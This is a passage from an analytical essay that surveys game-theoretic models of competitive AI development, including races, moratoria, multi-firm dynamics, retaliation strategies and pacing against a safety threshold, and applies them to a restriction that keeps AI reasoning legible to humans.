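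Unlike states, firms have governments above them. Tan suggests requiring a developer to deposit money before it deploys an advanced system and to forfeit the money if it deploys without independent safety certification. A regulator could enforce a legibility restriction the same way. In Tan's two-player model, fully aligning the developer's incentives requires a penalty of twice the loss each player would suffer in a disaster, because the disaster harms both. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage early deployment.

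### When the prize and the danger are both large

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) prove in *Racing to Ruin* that a bigger prize does not necessarily make firms race for longer. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. As the more advanced firm moves forward, the risk per unit of time of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits stays the same or rises. This risk comes only from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built with no further danger of disaster.

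A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the percentage gain in profits with the chance of disaster. Suppose another month would permanently raise its profits by 3 per cent and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. It should continue until the monthly risk reaches 3 per cent. The size of its profits doesn't matter here, because a firm with ten times the profits has ten times as much to gain and to lose.

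Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see at once when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would advance no further. No equilibrium goes beyond the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue.

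In one of their examples, the firms share a market according to how advanced each is, and the upper limit is

(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

Here β is how fast a firm's own progress enlarges its prize, γ is how strongly market share depends on being ahead, λ₀ is the initial danger, and κ is how fast the danger grows. With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the limit is 1.0 if the firms split the market evenly whatever they do (γ = 0) and 3.5 if γ = 1. Doubling λ₀ in the second case lowers the limit to 1.7. If λ₀ is at least β + γ/2, both firms stop immediately. The formula does not include the initial size of the prize.

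A larger market can even make firms stop sooner. In another example, progress lowers production costs, but firms in a large market already have such high profit margins that further savings add proportionally little. With one set of values, the firms stop at 0.59 when the market-size parameter is 5 and don't start at all when it is 9.

These results give some hope for restraint late in a race. While the danger is low, each firm does best to continue, whether or not its rival stops. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will, so they face a coordination problem. But a race may reach that point only after much dangerous development. The result also assumes that a disaster eliminates only profits, and that each firm sees immediately when its rival stops. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops.

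### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, considers whether two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which makes its development completely safe, or races, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. The other payoffs and the chances of winning depend on four variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the front-runner is ahead.
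- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose safely. The loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** what each state loses in a catastrophe. It can be larger than the value of winning.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how much chance affects who wins.

Racing against a rival that pauses is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15. Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state (0.85), let B be (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

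C ≥ W/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−B)) × *q* − 1.

It will pause even if it expects its rival to race if

C ≥ *s*W/(1 − *s*) × (e^B − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is 1.59 and the second is 8.86. If C is below 1.59, both race. Between the thresholds, each pauses if it trusts the other to, and above 8.86 each pauses whatever the other does. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the first threshold to 0.81, and raising σ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76. A state that is behind has a larger *q*, so it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to make it pause. With a gap of 0.2 and the original W and σ, the front-runner pauses and the follower races when C is between 1.35 and 3.56.

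The paper's main conclusion is that a moratorium isn't necessarily against a state's interest. This follows from the model because some values of C make a mutual pause stable. But applying the result to an actual moratorium is problematic because, in the formulas, one of the two states still wins safely when both pause. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a careful one.

Suppose instead that a moratorium meant nobody built superintelligence, and that any state that broke it alone was sure to build superintelligence first. If the states valued the status quo at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, C would have to be at least 2.33. If they thought the status quo was no better than losing, C would have to be at least 5.67. The model fits a legibility restriction better than a moratorium, because developers that keep their systems readable are still competing to win.

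σ has a similar problem. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas somebody always wins, so σ affects only who wins. Greater uncertainty favours pausing because it makes the winner more random, so a burst of speed improves a competitor's chances less. A government that doubted whether anyone could build superintelligence might not respond that way.

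The model also uses the same 15 per cent for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. A legibility restriction could slow a developer down a lot and prevent very little danger, or the reverse, so a model of such restrictions would have to vary the two quantities separately.

The paper also argues that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control, C, is rising. It cites open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. This is the weakest step in the argument because nobody has measured C. A poll finding that 61 per cent of Americans think AI threatens humanity does not show how a government would weigh that threat against losing to a rival. The government actions the paper cites are mostly from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues describe the second Trump administration as seeking global dominance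 in AI and showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Does a decisive advantage justify racing?

The strategic case for racing rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. A small lead might then become overwhelming military superiority before rivals could catch up. On this view, a country that held back could be permanently controlled by a hostile state, so it should accept a large risk of disaster to avoid coming second. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might reason the same way, tolerating a double-digit chance of losing control.

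Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more cautious version of the argument in 2024. He thought the United States should build a healthy lead, partly so that it could give up some of it to work on safety during the intelligence explosion. It could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

In the illustrative model, this argument concerns L, the loss from defeat. If defeat is twice as bad as disaster (L = 2 and D = 1), the limit on *m* is 1.18. If defeat is three times as bad, a race in which both sides keep the restriction is on average no better than a disaster, so any advantage is enough to justify defecting.

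Rendall and colleagues reply that the AI itself might win. A state that cuts corners and builds a superintelligence it can't control loses its independence to the system instead of to its rival, and its people may not survive. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack before the United States had superintelligence, or might refuse to accept American terms afterwards. The American government might not care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it, and an American monopoly could give someone the means to become a dictator at home.

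This reply convincingly answers the claim that defeat is worse than disaster. A state that thinks living under a rival's control would be intolerable has little reason to prefer the control of a machine with unknown aims, so its D should be at least as large as its L. But that only restores the limit on *m* to 1.67. Restraint is stable at higher values of *m* only if disaster is much worse than defeat, or more likely. At *m* = 3 and L = 1, for example, *p*₁ has to be at least 33 per cent if D is 1, but only 11 per cent if D is 4.

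The reply is stronger in one respect when the limit is on legibility, because a state that wins with systems whose plans nobody understands has given up one of its best ways of finding out whether it is in control.

Advocates of racing can also argue that the rival will race regardless, but Rendall and colleagues think the evidence for this is poor. The American government has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd in a decisive race. China doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though neither point rules out a secret programme.

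### Seeing different games

As in RAND's model, two rivals who disagree only about the danger can be in different games. Suppose that *m* is 2, L is 0.5 and D is 1. The cautious side thinks that one defection brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster and two bring 30 per cent. The confident side thinks these figures are 10 and 15 per cent.

| Side | T | R | P | S | Game it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
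| Cautious | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.20 | Stag hunt |
| Confident | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The cautious side would keep the restriction if it were at least 60 per cent sure that its rival would too. But if it knows what the confident side believes, it defects as well. Both end up worse off, by their own estimates, than if they had both kept the restriction, and better verification wouldn't help.

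The cautious side also cannot easily persuade its rival. A developer that only wanted its rival to slow down would issue the same warnings as one that was really afraid, so the confident side has a reason to discount them. Evidence that both sides could check, such as a dangerous failure either could reproduce, would be more persuasive.

*Racing to Ruin* suggests how much this kind of doubt matters. In one version of its model, each firm fears that the other may never stop, whatever the risk. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but a firm that sincerely thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way. With their example values, and an average delay of two time units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once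 and racing to disaster are both possible. These thresholds are low because stopping together is much more profitable than racing in this example.

People who agree about the danger of one defection can also disagree about whether a second adds to it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) gives a simple example in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players.

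If the damage adds up, so that two processes cost each player 2*r*, the game depends on *r*:

- At *r* = 1/4, both players go ahead, and both are better off than if neither had.
- At *r* = 3/4, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At *r* = 3/2, neither goes ahead, because the damage to a player itself outweighs its benefit.

If a second process adds no damage, the last case becomes a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one does, the other may as well enjoy some too. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, but suggests that people might drift into it if they had always lit small candles and then could only buy large ones.

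Conitzer thinks the truth about the damage probably lies between these extremes. He also describes an October 2026 event, run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Their suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure AI wouldn't send probes across the universe. He concluded that the group's members had very different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a more powerful version of today's AI, and others a system that conceives of the world so differently that people couldn't follow what it was doing. People who imagine the second outcome will value a legibility restriction much more than people who imagine the first.

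A public disagreement of this kind broke out in September 2026. Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, which is how a player in a stag hunt would answer. Saying this carries little risk while nobody expects the others to pause, so it is weak evidence of what he would do.

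President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismiss warnings about AI as overblown or self-serving. Concern about catastrophe had nonetheless put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

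Trump thinks the danger is low and that losing would be very bad. Either belief could make him see a prisoner's dilemma where the company heads see a stag hunt. Evidence that the danger was real would address the first belief. If the second matters more, he would also need some assurance that the United States would remain secure even if China got ahead.

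## What happens with more than two rivals

A restriction that depends on everyone keeping it becomes harder to trust as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to keep the legibility restriction. If they decide independently, the probability that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. This is just below the 60 per cent confidence that a developer with one equal rival needed at *m* = 1.5. With ten rivals, the probability falls to 35 per cent, and each rival would have to be 95 per cent likely to keep the restriction to bring it back to 60 per cent.

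Real developers' decisions are probably correlated. If all five respond to the same news, such as a breakthrough in latent reasoning, they will tend to keep or drop the restriction together. The chance that all five keep it could then be as high as 90 per cent, but if any developer dropped it, several probably would at once.

### More rivals, different payoffs

The 60 per cent threshold comes from a game between two players, and extra rivals change the payoffs too. In the illustrative model, each of *N* equal developers wins with probability 1/*N* if all restrain. A lone defector wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *N* − 1), provided there is no disaster. If one defection brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster, mutual restraint is stable up to these values of *m*:

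| Number of developers | Disaster only cancels the prize | Disaster also costs each developer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 5.40 |

When a disaster only cancels the prize, the limit falls towards 1.25 as the number of equal rivals grows. This is the same floor that applied to a follower far behind, because a developer with many equal rivals is also unlikely to win. At *m* = 1.5, two developers could keep the restriction if they trusted each other enough, but three could not, however much they trusted one another.

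If each developer would also lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, the limit falls and then rises again as the number of rivals grows. The loss stays the same, while defecting eventually adds less to a developer's chance of winning. But the table covers only a typical developer's temptation to defect, and a larger group is more likely to include one that thinks the danger is small.

### How one defection spreads

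In an example with six equal developers and *m* = 1.3, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent after one defection and 30 per cent after two or more. A disaster cancels the prize but doesn't otherwise affect payoffs. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.167 if all restrain and 0.165 if it alone defects, so mutual restraint is barely stable.

If one developer defects anyway, each of the others gets 0.127 by keeping the restriction and 0.138 by defecting too. Once a second has defected, further defections add no danger, so the rest also defect, and all six end up with 0.117 each. A developer that foresees this should keep the restriction only if it is about 97 per cent sure that each of its five rivals will do the same. With a single equal rival and the same *m*, 4 per cent would be enough.

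If a developer that is far behind defects, the others may not follow. Suppose there are five equal developers and a sixth with a tenth of their strength, and the sixth drops the restriction. If its weak system carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and a defection by one of the others would add 20 points, each of the five gets 0.191 by holding out and 0.187 by following, so they keep the restriction. But suppose the small developer's system is as dangerous as anyone else's, so that the chance of disaster is already 20 per cent and a second defection would raise it to 30. Each of the five then gets 0.156 by holding out and 0.168 by following. The small developer takes almost none of the prize in either case, but the others follow it in the second because their own restraint prevents less harm.

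*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) takes this to its extreme by assuming that the danger depends only on the least restrained player. A more careful player can then loosen its limits to match without adding any danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint. The player that values victory most determines how strict that level can be. There is also always an equilibrium in which every player is completely reckless, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

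Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay deploying AI to learn from their competitors' experiments. A developer unsure whether AI systems with unreadable plans are safe could likewise wait to see what happened to the first defector. Waiting would help only if failures were visible and survivable. Choi and colleagues also find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike.

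### The University of Chicago model

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. A developer under a legibility restriction faces a similar choice, because the computing and staff time used to make plans readable could instead speed up development.

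If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan's two-player model has the same logic.

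Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance that AGI is catastrophic depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry, by leaving developers with less to devote to reviewing plans. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

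### Why firms may welcome common rules

In the Chicago model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues that this offers a new way to understand AI companies' calls for regulation. A firm may want a rule that binds everyone because it would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

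The journalist Nafeez Ahmed gives a less generous explanation in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), arguing that AI firms use unproven warnings about extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Firms could have both motives. In the Chicago model, a more concentrated industry is safer, so a rule that drove out small firms could reduce the danger and also protect the large firms' profits. A large firm's support for a legibility restriction would be better evidence of concern about safety if the restriction greatly reduced that firm's own capability.

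A firm that slows down alone may also fail to influence the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe) by at least

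*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The threshold rises with *N* for two reasons. Each lab takes account of only 1/*N* of the danger that its own speed adds, and it has more rivals to take the prize from.

| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
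|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| All labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

For this scenario, Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing on capability and chose κ to produce that result, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

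If one of several equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 15 for five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. Having more labs therefore makes it less likely that one firm's commitment will spread in the way the Chicago model suggests, and strengthens the case for a rule that binds everyone.

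### Are two rivals worse than five?

Polborn, who helped write the Chicago paper, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier. In Polborn's model, risk is highest with two competitors, as long as nobody values the prize more than avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a 5 per cent advantage in strength gives an 81 per cent chance of beating a single rival. If risk rises steadily as players loosen their limits, as in one of Polborn's examples, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 42 per cent with two players, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten.

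The models disagree mainly about how an extra rival affects the danger. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its limits faces the full increase in risk however many rivals it has, but its extra chance of winning shrinks as rivals are added. In Gan's main version, each lab causes a smaller share of the total danger as the number of labs grows, so each has less reason to be careful. When Gan instead kept the danger from each lab constant, competitive pressure peaked at three labs, and a lab in a larger field could choose to go more slowly. The total risk still rose with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

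For a legibility restriction, then, having more rivals is most worrying if each unreadable system is a separate source of danger, and matters less if one such system could do all the harm by itself.

### Unsafe teams that move faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the problem with evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players copy those who do better. It simulates 100 teams that meet in races. Unsafe teams move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but a team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

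In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it, and they reach it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Teams therefore do better if all are safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

This doesn't mean that safe conduct spreads. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one and half the prize from another unsafe one, or three halves in all. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if

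*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, there are three regions:

- **Above 0.78:** safe conduct spreads, and teams are better off for it.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78:** unsafe conduct spreads, although all would do better if all were safe.
- **Below 0.33:** unsafe conduct spreads, and teams are better off for it.

In races between five teams, safe conduct spreads only when *p* is above 0.94, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33, so teams need outside help to reach the better outcome over a much wider range of *p*. One unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

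Han and colleagues make speed more decisive than it would often be in practice. In their model, an unsafe team always beats a safe one, even if *s* is only 1.01, and safe conduct then spreads between two teams only if *p* is above about 0.67. A legibility restriction that reduces capability only very slightly would not put a developer at such a disadvantage. Han and colleagues also measure welfare by the teams' own earnings, so outsiders could still be worse off in the region where unsafe conduct benefits the teams.

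When the final prize is far off, the income from each stage matters more, and safe conduct usually spreads. Han and colleagues also find a middle region where teams are too cautious and would earn more by taking risks.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, later dropped the assumption that any team is equally likely to meet any other. They placed teams in networks, where teams competed only with their neighbours. Giving every team four neighbours made almost no difference. In networks where a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct became less common under nearly all the conditions tested. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a small, well-connected minority.

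The teams in this simulation differ in their connections but not in their capability, so the simulation doesn't contradict the finding that a follower has more reason to defect than a front-runner. Its populations also had at least 100 teams, so it may describe the many companies that build products on AI better than the few that train the leading models, most of which compete directly with one another.

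### Firms inside rival states

A government can solve part of the problem by law. If it can punish any firm that drops the restriction, each firm can be confident that its domestic rivals will comply. But the government also competes with other countries, and may refuse to restrict its own firms because it fears that foreign ones will remain unrestricted.

Suppose two countries have three equal firms each, and a disaster cancels the prize but does no other harm. Acting independently, the six firms can sustain mutual restraint only up to *m* = 1.32. Now suppose each government controls its own firms and cares only that one of them wins. Suppose also that when all three firms in a country defect together, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the same as for one defector before. The two governments are then in the position of two equal developers, and can sustain restraint up to *m* = 1.67.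 At *m* = 1.5, they could keep a restriction that all six firms would have dropped, but each government would need to be 60 per cent sure that the other would keep it too. A government that was only 50 per cent sure would leave its firms unrestricted, including any that had asked for a rule.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development through coordination at two levels. He said companies in democracies should "establish common safety standards" and called for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

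American policy, by contrast, shows the pressure to race. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety.

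A government could also merge its firms into one project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* says this would seem to remove the incentive for Western projects to race each other, but the effect might be smaller than it appears. The merged project would still have foreign rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can sometimes help, because private firms may respond by being more careful too.

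### Developers outside any agreement

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. If such a developer has signed no agreement, it can drop the legibility restriction at any time. Suppose its restricted system is 60 per cent as strong as the signatories' systems. Without the restriction, its system would still be weaker than theirs at *m* = 1.5 and would overtake them only above *m* = 1.67. Below that point, the developer would take some customers from the signatories but be unlikely to win the race.

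A downloadable model might be dangerous enough to undermine the agreement. Nobody can watch what every copy is doing, and the signatories have less reason to stay restricted if their restraint no longer prevents much harm. Even a developer that releases only a readable model can't make its users keep it readable, since they can retrain it.

Openness could in theory have the opposite effect. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research increases the danger from all of them, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs release their work late and keep some research private, which restores the reward for being first. Gan also notes that published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the theoretical model leaves out. Releasing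 a model's weights doesn't reveal how its developer trained it, so it isn't equivalent to publishing research. Even if a government bans companies on its territory from offering an unreadable model, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

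## How the prospect of retaliation sustains restraint

In the illustrative model, each developer chooses once, so a defector never faces a response. Real developers build one system after another, so a developer that drops its legibility restriction has to consider what its rivals will do when they find out. If they drop theirs too, the defector's temporary advantage gives way to mutual defection. This prospect can keep restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

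### An advantage now, a loss later

Suppose two equal developers play the same prisoner's dilemma every quarter. Each gives a payoff next quarter only δ (delta) times the weight of the same payoff now. If one defects, the other notices after *k* quarters and then defects for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. The first developer gets T for *k* quarters and P in every quarter after that, when it could have had R throughout. Restraint is at least as good for it when

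δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If the payoffs in the illustrative model are quarterly, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent after one defection and 30 per cent after two, then R is 0.50 and P is 0.35.

| *m* | T | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 | Longest lag at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 16 quarters | 7 quarters |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 4 quarters | 2 quarters |

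In a single round, mutual restraint is unstable when *m* is above 1.67. When play is repeated at *m* = 3, a defector is 0.10 a quarter better off than under mutual restraint until its rival responds, and 0.15 a quarter worse off afterwards. With δ at 0.9, the prospect of retaliation deters defection even if detection takes two years.

Treating the payoffs as quarterly assumes that a disaster destroys only that quarter's prize. If a disaster also destroyed all later prizes, a 20 per cent risk every quarter would deter defection without any retaliation. At δ = 0.9, permanent mutual restraint is worth 5 in total, while a defector that nobody ever caught could expect at most 2.9.

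The more developers there are, the sooner a defection must be discovered for restraint to survive. At *m* = 3 and δ = 0.9, the longest lag that restraint can survive is eight quarters with two equal developers, four quarters with three, and three quarters with six. These figures assume that all the others defect when they discover the first defection.

The threat is also much weaker when defection is fairly safe. Suppose *m* is 1.5, one defection carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and two carry 2 per cent. A lone defector gains 0.094 a quarter. Once its rival responds, it is only 0.01 a quarter worse off than under mutual restraint, because the odds are even again and the added danger is small. At δ = 0.9, restraint then fails even if the rival responds after a single quarter. A company deciding whether its next coding assistant should reason in a form humans can follow would therefore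 need a stronger deterrent than the prospect of its rivals defecting too.

### Retaliation that hurts and that rivals would carry out

Economists have studied the same problem in firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) describes two firms that share a market at a high price. Either could take the whole market by charging slightly less, but a price war would then wipe out all profit. Both keep the price up if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. With three firms, δ has to be at least 2/3, because each firm's share is smaller, which leaves it less to lose from a price war and more to gain from undercutting.

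According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation works only if it hurts the defector enough to deter it and the other firms want to carry it out when the time comes. Firms are always willing to return to ordinary competition, but that may not hurt the defector enough. They sometimes choose a more targeted punishment. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's vessels. An AI developer could similarly cut a defector off from shared research or from its technology. This might hurt the defector more than if the developer dropped its own legibility restriction, and it would add no danger.

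In chicken, dropping the restriction in response would fail the second condition, so a developer would need some other way to retaliate.

If rivals notice a defection quickly, the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. At *m* = 3 and δ = 0.9, with a lag of two quarters, two quarters of mutual defection followed by a return to restraint would be enough to deter a developer. At *m* = 10, it would take five quarters of mutual defection. This assumes that developers can return to restraint, which may be hard once they have rebuilt their systems around latent reasoning.

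Retaliation can sustain restraint even when the lag in detecting defection is unpredictable. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies players who learn of each other's moves after random delays, and may never learn of some moves at all. It extends the folk theorem to this setting. The folk theorem is a standard result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation. That range also includes mutual defection, so the prospect of retaliation makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose it.

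### Racing ahead of safety

In the repeated game, the players start every quarter level, whatever happened before. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh by contrast study two firms whose progress accumulates. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1.

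There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

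e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit from advancing together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can race, or they can move at speed *g* and stay exactly at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, the rate is only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. Both therefore prefer pacing if the hazard is above the difference between these rates,

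(1 − *g*)(α − β).

A higher hazard is needed to make a firm slow down while its rival keeps racing. A firm that is ahead and drops from speed 1 to speed *g* gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and, for as long as it stays ahead, removes the danger. It gains by slowing, at least briefly, if the hazard is above

(1 − *g*)α.

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh compare these two cutoffs with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the varying hazard.

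With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table gives one constant hazard in each region, using a discount rate of 3 from one of the paper's examples. The values are total discounted profits, relative to current profits.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
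| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

If a unit of time is five years, the cutoffs correspond to annual chances of disaster of about 10 and 18 per cent. Those are high, but the example assumes that a racing firm's profits would grow by almost half every year if its rival stood still. Slower profit growth would lower both cutoffs.

The middle region resembles a stag hunt, since each firm wants to pace if the other will. A grim trigger sustains pacing there whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that a harsher threat wouldn't help, because a permanent race is the worst outcome a firm can face in any equilibrium. If the hazard is low enough that both firms would rather race, neither can deter the other by threatening to race.

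Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that care more about the future are at least as willing to pace as firms that care less. However, firms can also use reciprocity to take risks. For some values, they do better by taking long turns at dangerous development, each holding back while the other advances, than they do by pacing.

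### When a leader waits for its rival

A firm that is ahead may slow down and let its rival catch up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The growth rates and discount rate are those in the table, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces while the follower races, the gap closes after 0.2 units of time.

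Waiting is better for the leader than racing from the start only if it can expect the follower to slow down too after catching up. In that case, waiting is worth about 0.37 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing. If the follower kept racing, waiting would be worth only 0.340, because the leader would have given up its lead for a short period of safety. The threat of a renewed race gives the follower a reason to slow down once the two are level.

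A leader that has passed the threshold may pause until safety or the follower catches up, race a little further before pausing, or never stop. If safety is too far behind, waiting would mean giving up growth while remaining in danger for a long time.

This makes it important for restraint to start early. With a constant hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms that have overshot the threshold pause only if safety would catch up within about 0.07 units of time, or four months if a unit is five years. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to about 11 months. If safety would take longer to catch up, both race, even though they would have willingly paced themselves had they started at the threshold.

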